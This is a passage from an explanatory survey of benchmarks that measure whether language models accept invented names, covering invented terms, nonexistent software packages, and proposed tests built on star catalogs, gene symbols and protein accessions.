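Jung and Gonen tested 23 models, but only six, all small and open, on every name. On average, these six failed on 16.2% of questions about whether something exists, about 22% of questions about dates, about 29% of questions about places, and 33.4% of questions about what something means. Gemma 3 12B raises all these averages. It failed on 46% of existence questions and 87% of meaning questions. Without it, those two averages would be about 10% and 23%, so the gap between them does not depend on Gemma.

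The next table shows the percentage of failures on a smaller set of 1,060 invented terms.

| Model | Existence | Meaning | Date | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.8 | 37.0 | 7.0 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 6.3 | 41.6 | 14.1 | 27.1 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 3.2 | 8.0 | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 3.8 | 13.7 | 6.9 | 14.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3 | 26.4 | 0.9 | 3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.9 | 50.9 | 5.9 | 21.5 |
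| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1 | 54.8 | 55.0 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 32B | 9.4 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 59.0 |

Gemini 3.6 Flash, the newest model in the study, showed a similar pattern on 1,200 invented events, places and works. It failed on 9.0% of existence questions, 30.8% of questions about meaning, 14.3% of those about dates and 27.7% of those about places. It did worse than its predecessor, Gemini 3.5 Flash, on every measure except existence questions about terms, so newer versions are not always better. According to Jung and Gonen, chat products that search the web before answering often avoid these errors because a search that finds nothing prompts the model to abstain.

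Jung and Gonen asked three further sets of questions about terms, covering a word's origin, its use and its relation to other ideas. Models failed on these more often than on questions about dates and places.

### Size, reasoning and specialization

Larger models did not consistently fail less often. Within the Qwen 3 family, failures mostly declined up to 14 billion parameters and then rose. When asked where invented events took place, the smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, failed 33.3% of the time, the 14-billion model 16.1%, and the 32-billion model 43.1%.

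Results from the two Llama models suggest the same thing, but they are a poor test of size because the models belong to different releases. In HalluLens, two releases with 70 billion parameters had very different average false acceptance rates on invented names, 24.0% for Llama 3.1 and 40.8% for Llama 3.3. Within Llama 3.1, the rate rose from 13.2% at 8 billion parameters to 24.0% at 70 billion, then fell to 6.9% at 405 billion. Training choices probably explain more of this variation than size does.

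Reasoning models did well on direct questions about existence and badly on the others. Unlike *AbstentionBench*, Jung and Gonen didn't compare the reasoning models with versions of the same models without reasoning training, so they could not isolate the effect of that training. They did vary how much GPT-OSS 20B reasoned. When they raised the level from low to medium, the failure rate on questions about a term's place of origin fell from 72.7% to 43.9%. But the 43.9% covers only the quarter of answers that the model finished before reaching the length limit, and the unfinished answers may well have been about the harder names. At the high level, the model finished so few answers that Jung and Gonen reported no results.

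Extra training in a field helped one model and hurt two. On invented medical terms, MedGemma 4B failed 47.2% of the time, compared with 90.1% for the general Gemma model of the same size. BioMistral, a medical version of Mistral 7B, failed 76.0% of the time, compared with 66.8% for the original. SaulLM, a legal model also built on Mistral 7B, failed on 89.7% of invented legal terms, compared with 63.8% for the original. Knowing more of a field's vocabulary evidently doesn't teach a model to recognize terms that aren't part of it, and may even make invented terms easier for the model to explain.

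### Unfamiliar or nonexistent

Models' abstention rates on PhantomBench's invented names correlate much more strongly with their rates on rare real names (0.777) than with their rates on common ones (0.306). Jung and Gonen counted a name as rare if it appeared at most 15 times in Dolma and as common if it appeared at least 500 times.

They also sorted the abstentions by style. Some replies admitted ignorance, some suggested a typing error, some asked for context, some guessed from the parts of the name, and some declined while assuming that the thing was real. To compare two kinds of name, Jung and Gonen used the total variation distance,

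TVD = ½ Σ |pₖ − qₖ|,

where pₖ and qₖ are the shares of abstentions in style k for each kind of name. The distance is 0 if the mix of styles is identical and 1 if there is no overlap. The median across models was 0.09 between invented and rare names and 0.43 between invented and common ones.

Jung and Gonen conclude that researchers can use invented names in place of rare real ones, which is useful because they can make as many as they need. But the correlation doesn't prove that models fail to tell the two apart. If one model abstained on 90% of invented names and 50% of rare ones, and other models showed the same 40-point gap at lower levels, the correlation would be perfect even though every model distinguished the two. Only the gap, which selectivity measures, shows whether a model can tell them apart.

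Studies of obscure real facts also suggest that training affects whether models guess or decline. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) measured how often models gave a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions they did not answer correctly. The share was 89% to 97% for Google's smaller Gemma models, which fits Gemma 3's poor results on invented names. It was 98% to 99% for GPT-4.1 and its mini version, but only 3% to 4% for the smaller GPT-5 models. Such a large change between generations from one company is more likely to reflect a change in training than in knowledge.

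### Invented software packages

Programmers install packages of ready-made code by name from public registries, such as npm for JavaScript, crates.io for Rust and PyPI for Python. A name belongs to an npm package only because somebody published a package under it, so the list of public packages is complete in the same way as the list of HD numbers. Companies can also keep private packages, which are not on the public list.

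Dasu and colleagues wrote 270 requests that no program could satisfy. Some ask for something mathematically impossible. Others name a package, a programming feature or a protocol that does not exist, such as "add the serde_ultra crate and use it to serialize a struct to JSON" (a crate is a Rust package). Each request comes with a short memo explaining why it cannot be met; for serde_ultra, the memo names the package and the registry that lacks it. The 91 comparison requests differ only as much as needed to make the task feasible, for instance by naming a real package that does the same job.

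The researchers gave all 361 requests to 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download. On the impossible requests, the models produced code or claims with no real basis 54% of the time and refused 31% of the time. In the remaining 15%, they gave a sound answer without refusing, for example by correcting a misspelled name. They refused only one of 1,547 feasible requests.

Invented packages were among the hardest items. The models accepted 94% of the nonexistent npm packages, 87% of the Rust packages and 63% of the Python packages. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model at 671 billion parameters, accepted all 22 npm and Rust names. When asked about an npm package called "dotenv-vault-lite", it gave an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. The best model overall, MiniMax-M3, accepted half of these names. It attributed one of them, "@secure-io/sanitize", to Microsoft.

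Larger models improved much more on impossible mathematics than on invented names. From the smallest group of models to the largest, the failure rate fell from 84% to 32% on theoretical impossibilities, but only from 88% to 61% on plausible but nonexistent packages and features. A model can learn from textbooks that no program solves the halting problem, but it has no similar text about unpublished packages or unused star numbers. The smaller models also ran in a compressed form that can reduce quality, so the effect of size is not entirely clear. The two GPT-OSS models, with 20 and 120 billion parameters, failed almost equally often on nonexistent packages and features (79% and 80%).

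When the requested name was a slight misspelling of a real package, the models failed only 14% of the time. They almost never recognized that a plausible new name like serde_ultra was invented, although it too is a near miss absent from the registry. This difference largely disappears with numbers, because a star number with one wrong digit looks like any other star number. Near misses made by different methods therefore need separate scores.

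Failure rates also varied with wording. Dasu and colleagues put each request into one of ten settings. Models failed on 64% of requests that began "For our internal docs" and 43% of those from somebody learning the language. The 95% interval for the gap between the internal-documents setting and two question-like settings was wide, at 8 to 34 percentage points. Each request appeared in only one setting, so some of the gap may come from differences between the requests. Because wording may affect the results, a test should use the same wording for real and nonexistent items.

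Differences between requests accounted for 34% of the variation in outcomes, and differences between models accounted for 15%. The test used only 12 npm requests and 10 Rust requests, so the gap between 94% and 87% could easily disappear with a different set of names.

*Refusing the Impossible* covers no closed commercial models. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) covers four, along with one open model, but it measures how often models invent packages when writing code. The rates ran from 3.63% of package mentions for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.02% for GPT-5.4-mini, close to the best results from 2024. These rates are far below the rates at which models accept made-up names supplied by a user. The models and units differ, but the contrast suggests that a model that rarely invents names can still accept a false one from a user.

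Both habits create a security risk because an attacker can publish malicious code under a name that models tend to invent or accept, a practice known as slopsquatting. A nonexistent name can therefore become real at any time, so a test needs a dated copy of the registry.

### What the four benchmarks miss

Except for the package requests, none of these tests uses a registry to prove that a name is unused. The search of Dolma comes closest because it covers so much text, but Dolma ends in 2023 and may not contain a real thing's exact name. This is a bigger problem for codes than for words. Few people have written about HD 300000, so a text search might well miss it and lead researchers to conclude that a real star doesn't exist. The search could also find "HD 400000" in a typing error, leading them to discard a valid test item. A web search has similar weaknesses, and its results change from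 day to day, so another researcher may be unable to repeat the check.

The benchmarks contain very few coded identifiers. Package names are the closest, but a name like "dotenv-vault-lite" indicates what the package does, so a model can write a believable manual from the name alone. A protein accession or drug code gives a model much less information, which might make it more careful. Models might equally be less careful with codes, because an unissued code doesn't look strange in the way that "entermolecule chemistry" does. PhantomBench provides slight evidence that they would be less careful, since models accepted natural-looking names more often, though the correlations were only about 0.2.

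The tests also classify names only as existing or nonexistent. They include no names that an authority has withdrawn or merged with another entry, although a model's training data may contain a lot of text about such names. Dasu and colleagues come closest, with requests for a real package in the wrong language, such as a JavaScript library in Python. Such a request is similar to looking in SNOMED CT for a medical code that is valid only in LOINC.

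A registry can show that a name is unused, but researchers still have to decide whether a reply treated it as real. UnknownBench searched replies for keywords that signal an apology or denial, which takes little compute but can miss a denial in unexpected words. The three later benchmarks used language models as judges. Bang and colleagues found that their judge's labels matched people's on 94.8% of 440 replies, and Dasu and colleagues found 94% agreement on 138. This agreement is high enough to distinguish a model that accepts 90% of invented names from one that accepts 20%. It is too low to measure the lowest rates reliably, such as Llama 3.1 405B's 2.3% on names written by models, because the judge's error rate could be larger than the rate being measured.

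Judges also follow different rules. If a model warns that a package may not exist and then explains how to install it, Dasu and colleagues count the reply as a failure. Such replies made up 19% of the failures they recorded. Jung and Gonen's judge could count the same reply as an abstention if the warning was strong enough. Their rule also gives full credit to some replies that reject an invented name and then invent something else. Asked about the "Delta Air train crash", Qwen 3 8B correctly replied that there seemed to be no well-documented event of that name. It then described a Delta plane grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near Atlanta's airport, which the researchers marked as a hallucination. Since some abstentions contain false claims, a judge needs to record separately whether the model rejected the name and whether the rest of its reply was true.

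## Star catalogs

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of language models on star catalog numbers. The closest work uses alerts from the Zwicky Transient Facility, a survey that looks for changes in the night sky. In *AstroAlertBench* (2026), 13 models classified 1,500 of these alerts, including 300 false detections that they should have rejected. This tests how well models read images and measurements, not whether they know which catalog numbers exist. The test of twenty star numbers at the end of this discussion is therefore only a design, and its replies are invented.

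Five catalogs supply five different kinds of test item.

| Catalog | Numbering | Is the list closed? | Item it supplies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henry Draper (HD) | 1 to 359083 | Yes | A number past the end |
| Bright Star (HR) | 9,110 entries | Yes | An entry that is not a star |
| Hipparcos (HIP) | 1 to 118322 with 138 gaps, plus 34 higher numbers | Yes | A gap inside the range |
| New General (NGC) | 1 to 7840 | Yes, as a list of numbers | A number with no real object behind it |
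| Gaia, third release | 1.8 billion long numbers | Only within one release | A number whose digits match no place in the sky |

### Henry Draper and Bright Star numbers

The HD numbers have no known gaps, so a tester who wants a nonexistent one has to choose a number above 359083. The number of stars matches the length of the range, but this doesn't quite prove that every lower number is in use. HEASARC notes that the stars of a multiple system share one HD number, so a number listed twice could offset a missing one in the count. A tester should look up each supposedly real number before using it.

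The real stars used for comparison should come from the top of the HD catalog's range, because a model that tends to reject large numbers will reject those past the end as readily as one that has learned where the catalog stops. Harvard published the last block of the catalog as charts instead of tables, and according to HEASARC, astronomers hardly used it before a team converted it in the 1990s. HD 359000 is a much fairer comparison for HD 360000 than a star from the first few thousand.

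The Bright Star Catalogue assigns HR numbers to stars visible to the naked eye. It has 9,110 entries but only 9,096 stars, according to CDS, the Strasbourg data center that runs SIMBAD. The other 14 are novae or objects outside our galaxy that were in the original 1908 list, and the editors kept them to preserve the numbering. If a tester asks for the spectral type of one of these 14 entries, a model is wrong if it supplies one or denies that the entry exists. The catalog also has a Supplement of fainter stars, and a tester should check how the Supplement labels them before treating numbers above 9110 as unused.

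### Gaps in the Hipparcos numbers

Hipparcos was a European Space Agency (ESA) satellite that measured star positions from 1989 to 1993. Its catalog is the most useful of the five for a test because the agency published a list of the gaps. ESA's *The Hipparcos and Tycho Catalogues* (1997) gives 118,218 entries. The main range runs from 1 to 118322, with 138 numbers missing, and another 34 stars have numbers above 120000. The figures agree:

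118,322 − 138 + 34 = 118,218.

The gaps arose after the Hipparcos Input Catalogue Team numbered the satellite's targets in 1988, before the launch, roughly in order of right ascension (the sky's equivalent of longitude). After the launch, the project dropped some targets and gave numbers above 120000 to stars that would otherwise have been more than 20 places out of order. A missing number may therefore have belonged to a star on an early working list, although no star has it in the final catalog. One missing number, 99413, appeared in the published list of targets before ESA deleted it, so a tester should leave it out.

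The 34 numbers above 118322 can mislead testers as well as models. HIP 119005 does not exist, but HIP 120005 does, so a tester who assumed the catalog stopped at 118322 would mark a correct answer about HIP 120005 as a hallucination.

Brightness is a better property to ask about than distance, motion or position. Only one entry lacks a visual magnitude, the standard measure of a star's brightness, on which lower numbers mean brighter stars. By contrast, ESA gives no usable distance or motion for 263 entries, so a model that says it has no distance for one of these stars may be right. Catalog numbers follow right ascension, so a model could place the missing HIP 60606 about halfway around the sky without knowing anything about it.

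### NGC numbers with nothing behind them

John Dreyer's New General Catalogue of 1888 lists 7,840 star clusters, nebulae and what astronomers now know to be galaxies. Dreyer compiled it from the reports of many observers, most of whom described what they saw through a telescope. At some of the positions, later astronomers have found nothing that fits the description, so the catalog number is valid but refers to no real object.

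The NGC lists nonexistent objects like any others, so a tester has to rely on a later revision to identify them, and astronomers sometimes disagree about which object an early observer saw. Some objects also have two numbers, such as the galaxy listed as both NGC 6 and NGC 20. *Starhash* (Killestein, 2026), a partly playful proposal for naming places in the sky with three words, points out that the NGC also gave new numbers to well-known objects that already had names. A model that describes one of these objects under its other name or number has not made a mistake.

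A model that repeats Dreyer's description of an object at an empty position is repeating a catalog error rather than inventing an object. These items test whether a model's answers reflect the later correction, so their scores should stay separate from scores on unused numbers.

### Gaia numbers

Gaia, the successor to Hipparcos, observed far more stars. Its third release, from 2022, lists 1,811,709,771 sources. According to ESA's *Gaia Data Release 3 documentation*, each source number combines four smaller numbers:

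source number = 2³⁵p + 2³²c + 2⁷r + k,

where p is a small patch of sky, c is a code for the data center that created the entry, r is a running number within the patch, and k is a component number. There are 201,326,592 patches, numbered from zero. Any source number of 6,917,529,027,641,081,856 or more therefore corresponds to no patch at all.

Proxima Centauri, the star nearest to the Sun, is Gaia DR3 5853498713190525696. Dividing that number by 2³⁵ and ignoring the remainder gives patch 170,359,234. Dividing by 2⁵⁹ instead gives the larger region that contains the patch. These regions are numbered 0 to 11, and Proxima is in region 10, in the southern sky. If a tester changes the first digit from 5 to 7, the same division gives region 13, which does not exist.

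A tester can also use the real number in a question with a false premise, such as one about "the star Gaia DR3 5853498713190525696, near the North Star". The arithmetic alone proves the premise false.

If the tester changes the last digit from 6 to 7, the patch stays the same and only the component number changes, from 0 to 1. The new number passes every check on its digits, so the tester has to search the release to find out whether any source has it. Most such numbers will be unused, because the average patch contains nine sources and the format allows more than 33 million running numbers in each.

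The list is closed only within a release. ESA warns that a star's number may change between releases, and that the same number may refer to different stars in different releases. ESA's *crowded_field_source*, a later table of stars in dense clusters, uses its own data-center code, 6. A question should therefore specify "Gaia DR3" rather than just "Gaia".

Unlike the shorter numbers, these test whether a model checks the digits without being told to. No model is likely to have memorized 1.8 billion of them, but one that can run code could reject region 13 by arithmetic.

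### What SIMBAD can settle

A tester might try looking up each name in SIMBAD instead. On April 2, 2026, it held 20,519,704 objects under 70,197,242 names, according to CDS's *SIMBAD Astronomical Database*. Its name resolver returns an object's position for any of these names. Other services rely on it, including the Hubble Space Telescope's archive. A module called *sesame* handles variations in spelling, so "alf Lyr" and "Vega" lead to the same star.

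A successful search shows that astronomers have used the name, but a search can fail for several reasons, the simplest being how the tester typed the name. Wenger and colleagues explain, for example, that some Greek letters need a dot after the abbreviation ("mu." for μ). They advise searching by coordinates when a name search fails, because SIMBAD may list the object under another name. A tester can't do this for an unused number, which has no coordinates.

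SIMBAD also lacks some real objects, including those that nobody has studied and, according to *What is in SIMBAD?* (Oberto, Loup and Allen, 2016), those whose papers the staff have not yet processed. *What is SIMBAD?* (Loup, Allen and colleagues, 2016) says that including everything was conceivable until the early 1990s. CDS once loaded some large surveys whole, but its *Large catalogues in SIMBAD* explains that it stopped because the number of objects was growing so fast and astronomers study only a small share of them. Even if every object in SIMBAD were a Gaia source, about 99% of Gaia's sources would still be missing. The SIMBAD team's *What Is SIMBAD, and What Is It Not?* warns against using the database as a catalog.

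*Predicting New Concept-Object Associations in Astronomy by Mining the Literature* (2026) used GPT-5-mini to extract object names from 290,501 papers. After the researchers removed malformed names and non-objects, 376,692 different names remained, and SIMBAD recognized only 43% of them. The recognized names accounted for 71% of the remaining mentions, so the failures were mostly among names that appear rarely. The model may have garbled or invented some of the unrecognized names, but the figures can't show how many, because a real name that SIMBAD lacks fails in the same way. The 57% failure rate therefore shouldn't be treated as a hallucination rate, a mistake that a closed registry prevents.

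SIMBAD is more reliable for catalogs that CDS has loaded in full. Wenger and colleagues say that these include Hipparcos, so a failed search for a HIP number is good evidence that no star has it. ESA's list of gaps in the numbering is stronger evidence, because ESA issued the numbers.

### Planets that astronomers withdraw

Catalog numbers for stars rarely change status, but planets around other stars sometimes do. In 2008 astronomers announced that they had photographed a planet, Fomalhaut b, orbiting the star Fomalhaut, and in 2015 the International Astronomical Union named it Dagon. Later Hubble images showed the object spreading out and fading, and in 2020 researchers concluded that it was probably a cloud of dust from a collision. A great deal of text still describes it as a planet.

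A name can even be reassigned to a different planet. In 2018 astronomers reported a planet that circled Barnard's Star every 233 days and called it Barnard's Star b. Other researchers later attributed the signal to activity on the star. In 2024 a team found another planet that orbits the star about every three days, and that planet is now called Barnard's Star b. The answer to "How long is a year on Barnard's Star b?" has therefore changed from 233 days to about three, and for a period in between, the question referred to a planet whose existence was in doubt.

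Official tables need corrections too. According to ESA's *Gaia Data Release 3*, the agency found a problem in a table of planetary transits after publishing it on June 13, 2022. A tester who includes planets should therefore save a dated copy of the planet list and score withdrawn planets separately. For Fomalhaut b, for example, the best reply is that astronomers announced it as a planet but now think it was dust.

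### A test with twenty star numbers

The Hipparcos Catalogue is a good first test because it has both gaps in its numbering and unused numbers past the end. The gap numbers below are every 27th number on ESA's list, after removing 99413. The numbers past the end come from the empty stretch between 118323 and 120000. Each unused number is paired with a real one that has the same number of digits and is either 2 higher or 2,000 lower. Because both steps are even, the real and unused numbers have the same proportion of odd and even numbers.

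| Gap | Real partner | Past the end | Real partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31077 | 31079 | 118415 | 116415 |
| 49550 | 49552 | 118768 | 116768 |
| 67295 | 67297 | 119042 | 117042 |
| 90688 | 90690 | 119386 | 117386 |
| 115426 | 115428 | 119713 | 117713 |

The tester asks two questions about each number, always in the same words and in a new conversation, with web search turned off:

- Existence question: "Is there a star numbered HIP 31077 in the Hipparcos Catalogue?"
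- Presupposing question: "What is the visual magnitude of HIP 31077 in the Hipparcos Catalogue?"

Astronomers make the copying errors that can lead to the second question. Killestein mentions that astronomers have privately described single-character errors in the names of astronomical events, and asked to remain anonymous because the incidents were embarrassing.

That makes 40 replies. The invented examples below cover the main cases.

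| Number | Question | Invented reply | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31077 (unused) | Existence | "Yes, it is in the catalog." | False acceptance |
| 31077 (unused) | Presupposing | "I can't confirm this, but it is about 8.4." | False acceptance |
| 31077 (unused) | Presupposing | "I don't have that figure." | Abstention |
| 119042 (unused) | Presupposing | "There is no such entry." | Correct denial |
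| 31079 (real) | Presupposing | "Its magnitude is 7.9." | Acceptance |
| 31079 (real) | Existence | "I doubt that this number was ever used." | False rejection |

The second reply counts as a false acceptance despite its warning, because the user still comes away with a made-up figure.

Accuracy needs a separate score, and even a nearly correct magnitude is weak evidence that a model has information about the star. ESA gives magnitudes of 9.10 for HIP 1 and 9.27 for HIP 2, so a model that always guessed 9 would come close on both. A question about a famous star is a useful extra check. If a model can't identify HIP 25336 as Bellatrix, a bright star in Orion (magnitude 1.64, according to ESA), it may not be able to connect HIP numbers with stars.

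Suppose that a model produced these counts:

| Question | Gap numbers treated as real | Numbers past the end treated as real | Real stars treated as real | Real stars denied or doubted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Presupposing | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

On the existence questions, the false acceptance rate is 60% and the false rejection rate is 10%, so selectivity is 90 − 60 = 30 points. On the presupposing questions, the false acceptance rate is 70%, the false rejection rate is zero, and selectivity is 10 points.

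The five "yes" answers about gap numbers are less serious than the four invented magnitudes. All but 138 of the first 118,322 numbers belong to stars, so a model that answers "yes" for every number in that range will be right 99.9% of the time. But knowing that a star probably exists doesn't tell anyone how bright it is. The model also gave magnitudes for three numbers past the end of the catalog, although it had answered "yes" for only one such number when asked directly. If both tests used the same numbers, it gave magnitudes for at least two stars whose existence it had not confirmed.

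Unless a model has memorized ESA's list, it can't distinguish HIP 31077 from HIP 31079. Its selectivity on gap numbers will be close to zero however cautiously it answers, and its best reply to both magnitude questions is that it doesn't know. Gap numbers therefore mainly test whether a model invents data, while numbers past the end also test whether it has learned the catalog's limits, so the two sets need separate scores. A tester can add some of the 34 real stars above 120000 to check whether a model that rejects high numbers also rejects real ones.

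Twenty numbers are enough to test the questions and the scoring, but not to compare models. With 7 false acceptances out of 10, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 40% to 89%. A full test could be much larger, because the catalog has 137 usable gaps and 1,678 unused numbers between 118323 and 120000. If a model accepted 70% of all 137 gap numbers, the interval would narrow to about 62% to 77%.

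## Gene and protein databases

Biologists often use names for genes and proteins that no registry has approved, so a tester can easily mistake a real name for an invented one. For example, a sample record in UniProt's *User Manual* (2025) gives "Hanukkah factor" as another name for granzyme A, a protein that helps immune cells kill other cells. A tester who searched only approved names wouldn't find "Hanukkah factor" and might mark a model wrong for describing it correctly.

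The two main registries are the HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee (HGNC) and UniProt. HGNC approves symbols for human genes, such as GZMA for the granzyme A gene. UniProt, a database run by European, Swiss and American institutes, assigns proteins codes called accessions, such as P12544 for granzyme A.

### How HGNC approves and withdraws symbols

HGNC, a team at the University of Cambridge, is the only authority worldwide that assigns standard names to human genes. It handles requests for new symbols from scientists, journals and other databases. It gives each gene one symbol, a longer name and a permanent number, which for GZMA is HGNC:4708. Seal, Braschi and colleagues (2025) report in *Genenames.org* that its list contained 44,476 genes in September 2025. Of these, 19,294 code for proteins. Most of the rest are genes for RNA that doesn't code for protein, or pseudogenes, which resemble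 working genes but can't produce a working protein.

HGNC doesn't always accept the name that a gene's discoverers chose. One group published a gene as "MP31", short for "micropeptide of 31 amino acids". HGNC doesn't allow symbols to include the number of amino acids, so it approved MLDHR instead. The original paper still uses MP31, and a model trained on it may have learned only that name for the gene.

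Approved symbols also change. HGNC replaced C20orf27, a placeholder based on the gene's position, with ADISSP after researchers learned more about the gene. In 2019 it decided to replace every symbol that Microsoft Excel was turning into a date, such as MARCH1, which is now MARCHF1. Each gene has a permanent number, so a tester should store it along with the symbol.

HGNC's *Frequently asked questions* distinguishes two kinds of withdrawal. "Symbol Withdrawn" means that the gene now has a different symbol. "Entry Withdrawn" means that researchers have since shown that the gene does not exist. Symbols of withdrawn entries resemble the NGC numbers that correspond to no object, but they are easier to use in a test because HGNC itself marks them as withdrawn.

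A tester can check a candidate symbol with HGNC's Multi-Symbol Checker, which searches approved, previous, withdrawn and alias symbols. If the search finds nothing, HGNC has not approved the symbol. An empty result is weaker evidence that nobody uses the symbol, because HGNC's curators collect aliases from papers and other databases and may have missed some. HGNC also keeps requests confidential until it approves them, so a symbol with no results could become official soon after the check.

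The naming rules make it easy to construct fake gene symbols that closely resemble real ones. According to HGNC, a long RNA gene that lies between protein-coding genes and has no known function gets the letters LINC and a five-digit number, as in LINC01018. An RNA gene on the opposite DNA strand from a protein-coding gene gets that gene's symbol plus "-AS" and a number, as in FAS-AS1. A tester can change the number until the checker finds no match.

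LINC symbols make better test items because their numbers carry no information about the gene. A made-up symbol beginning with "FAS-AS" contains the name of the neighboring gene, so a model could use it to infer a chromosome. Placeholders like C17orf50 are worse because they include the chromosome number, 17.

Some real entries also make poor comparison items. HGNC's *Symbol report help* explains that a gene marked "reserved" has a name but has never been placed on any version of the human genome. A model that can't name such a gene's chromosome may therefore be correct.

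### Aliases and shared names

*BELB*, by Garda, Weber-Genzel and colleagues (2023), a benchmark for matching names in biomedical papers to database entries, indicates how common aliases are. NCBI Gene, the US National Center for Biotechnology Information's database of genes from all species, had 42.3 million entries and 105.6 million names. Each entry has exactly one primary name, so about 60% of the names are aliases.

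Garda and colleagues also found that 47.37% of the names were homonyms, meaning they belonged to more than one entry. Only 8.32% of the homonyms were primary names. Many homonyms must be shared across species, since nomenclature committees try to give matching genes in different animals the same symbol. The 47.37% figure therefore overstates how often two human genes share a name. A question should specify "the human gene", because a symbol that no human gene has may belong to a gene in a mouse or a fly.

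Shared gene names can change a benchmark's results. One system, GenBioEL, identified 86% of the genes mentioned in a set of papers when any gene with the right name counted as correct, but 21% when it had to pick one of those genes at random.

Database entries can also merge. For example, NCBI replaced entry 4197, for a gene known as MDS1, with entry 2122. Such changes affected less than 0.1% of the mentions in *BELB*'s two gene test sets but 4.56% in one chemical test set, where even a perfect system would have appeared to make errors. A tester should check for replaced entries even if they are rare.

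### UniProt accessions

UniProt accessions have six or ten characters. They have no check digit, so any string that follows the pattern could be real. There are two six-character patterns:

| First | Second | Third | Fourth and fifth | Sixth | Possible strings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O, P or Q | Digit | Letter or digit | Letter or digit | Digit | 13,996,800 |
| Any other letter | Digit | Letter | Letter or digit | Digit | 77,500,800 |

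There are 26 letters and 10 digits, so a position that allows either has 36 possibilities. The totals are

3 × 10 × 36 × 36² × 10 = 13,996,800

23 × 10 × 26 × 36² × 10 = 77,500,800

which add up to 91,497,600.

In a notice to users, UniProt predicted that it would run out of six-character accessions in 2014 and announced a ten-character format. A random six-character string that fits the pattern may well be a real accession, so a tester has to look it up. Even P12345, which looks like a placeholder, is the accession for a rabbit enzyme.

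UniProt's ten-character accession format allows about 26 trillion strings. If UniProt had issued 250 million of them, a random string would have about a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a real accession. Two published examples, A0A022YWF9 and A0A0P7VRI8, both begin with "A0A", which suggests that UniProt assigns accessions roughly in order. If so, changing the last character of a real accession is much more likely to produce another real one than choosing all ten characters at random.

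When UniProt merges two entries, the combined entry keeps both accessions. The first is the primary accession and any others are secondary. Granzyme A, for example, has two secondary accessions, A4PHN1 and Q6IB36. Rarely, UniProt splits an entry, and every new entry keeps the old accession, which then refers to more than one protein. UniProt drops an accession only if it removes all the data associated with that accession. It publishes lists of deleted accessions, and the UniSave archive stores past versions of entries.

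According to UniProt's list of search fields, searching for an accession now finds only primary accessions, and secondary ones need a separate search. A tester who skipped the second search could wrongly conclude that A4PHN1 never existed.

Deletions have recently become far more common. UniProt (2025) announced that it would keep mainly the proteins of selected reference organisms, which could reduce the database by 43%. The Enzyme Function Initiative expected the total to fall from about 253 million entries to about 141 million by spring 2026 (*UniProt Updates*, 2025). In January 2026, partway through the change, UniProt (2026) had 203,130,941 entries.

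The deleted proteins are still real, and UniProt keeps their sequences in an archive called UniParc. A model trained before the change may correctly describe a protein that a tester can no longer find in the main database. The safest real items come from Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of UniProt, because the change doesn't remove its entries. Swiss-Prot had 576,073 entries in November 2026, according to UniProt (2026).

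The best reply to a question depends on which kind of record the tester finds:

| Query | Status | Best reply |
|---|---|---|
| GZMA | Approved symbol | Answer the question |
| CTLA3 | Another name for GZMA | Answer, and mention GZMA |
| MARCH1 | Former symbol of MARCHF1 | Answer, and mention the new symbol |
| A4PHN1 | Secondary accession of granzyme A | Answer, and mention P12544 |
| A symbol marked "Entry Withdrawn" | Gene shown not to exist | Explain the withdrawal |
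| An accession on UniProt's deleted list | Entry removed | Mention the removal; describing the old entry is not an invention |
| A LINC number with no match | Never approved | Say that HGNC has no such symbol |

### GeneTuring

*Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring* (Shang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tests what models know about real genes, using 1,600 questions in 16 modules of 100. Models have to name the chromosome a gene is on in one module and give the official symbol for an alias in another. Other modules cover diseases or DNA sequences. The researchers collected three replies to each question from ten systems, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and graded all 48,000 by hand.

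A reply counted as a hallucination if the model understood the question but its answer scored zero. If the model said that it couldn't answer, the reply counted as "incapacity awareness" instead. The overall score dropped by one point for a completely wrong answer but didn't change for an admission of ignorance.

In the module closest to a registry test, models convert codes from Ensembl, a genome database, into gene symbols. For example, ENSG00000145649 converts to GZMA. GPT-4o got 99% of these questions wrong without web access and 99% right with it. Models seldom responded that they couldn't convert a code. They responded much more often that they couldn't identify a stretch of DNA, perhaps because a code looks like something a knowledgeable person could recognize.

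Web access helped with some questions but made little difference to GPT-4o's answers about single-letter variations in DNA, probably because few web pages discuss any particular one. SeqSnap, a version of GPT-4o that the researchers connected to NCBI's databases, located all the variations correctly, so a registry is a better source than a web search for obscure identifiers.

GeneTuring takes its genes, aliases and codes from real records, so none of its 1,600 questions names a nonexistent gene. The closest it comes to a false premise is a module that asks whether a gene codes for a protein, because some of the genes, though real, do not. The 99% error rate is therefore not a false acceptance rate. A model that invents symbols for real codes would probably do the same for unissued ones, but GeneTuring didn't test this.

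### Knowing a protein but not its code

A model may fail on a code even if it knows a lot about the thing the code refers to. Saadi and Wang (2026) showed this with 896 approved drugs in *Same Molecule, Different Knowledge*. They referred to each drug by its common name, its systematic chemical name and its SMILES string, which represents a molecule's structure in letters and symbols (aspirin's is CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O).

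In a test of seven open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the largest, Qwen2 72B, correctly answered what a drug treats 43.5% of the time when the question used the drug's common name and 0.9% when it used the SMILES string. Difficulty reading the string does not alone explain this gap, because the same model did better with the string (84.3%) than with the name (71.0%) when asked whether the molecule contained a benzene ring, a feature visible in its structure.

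The models also failed on drugs they could identify. ChemDFM-v2.0-14B, a model trained for chemistry, correctly named 62 of the drugs from their SMILES strings. It correctly stated what 40.3% of those 62 treat when given the name, but only 3.2% when given the string. Saadi and Wang call this "cross-identifier binding failure". Most of the other models named too few drugs for this comparison to mean much, but an easier test, in which models chose the right name from two options, gave the same result for all six models tested.

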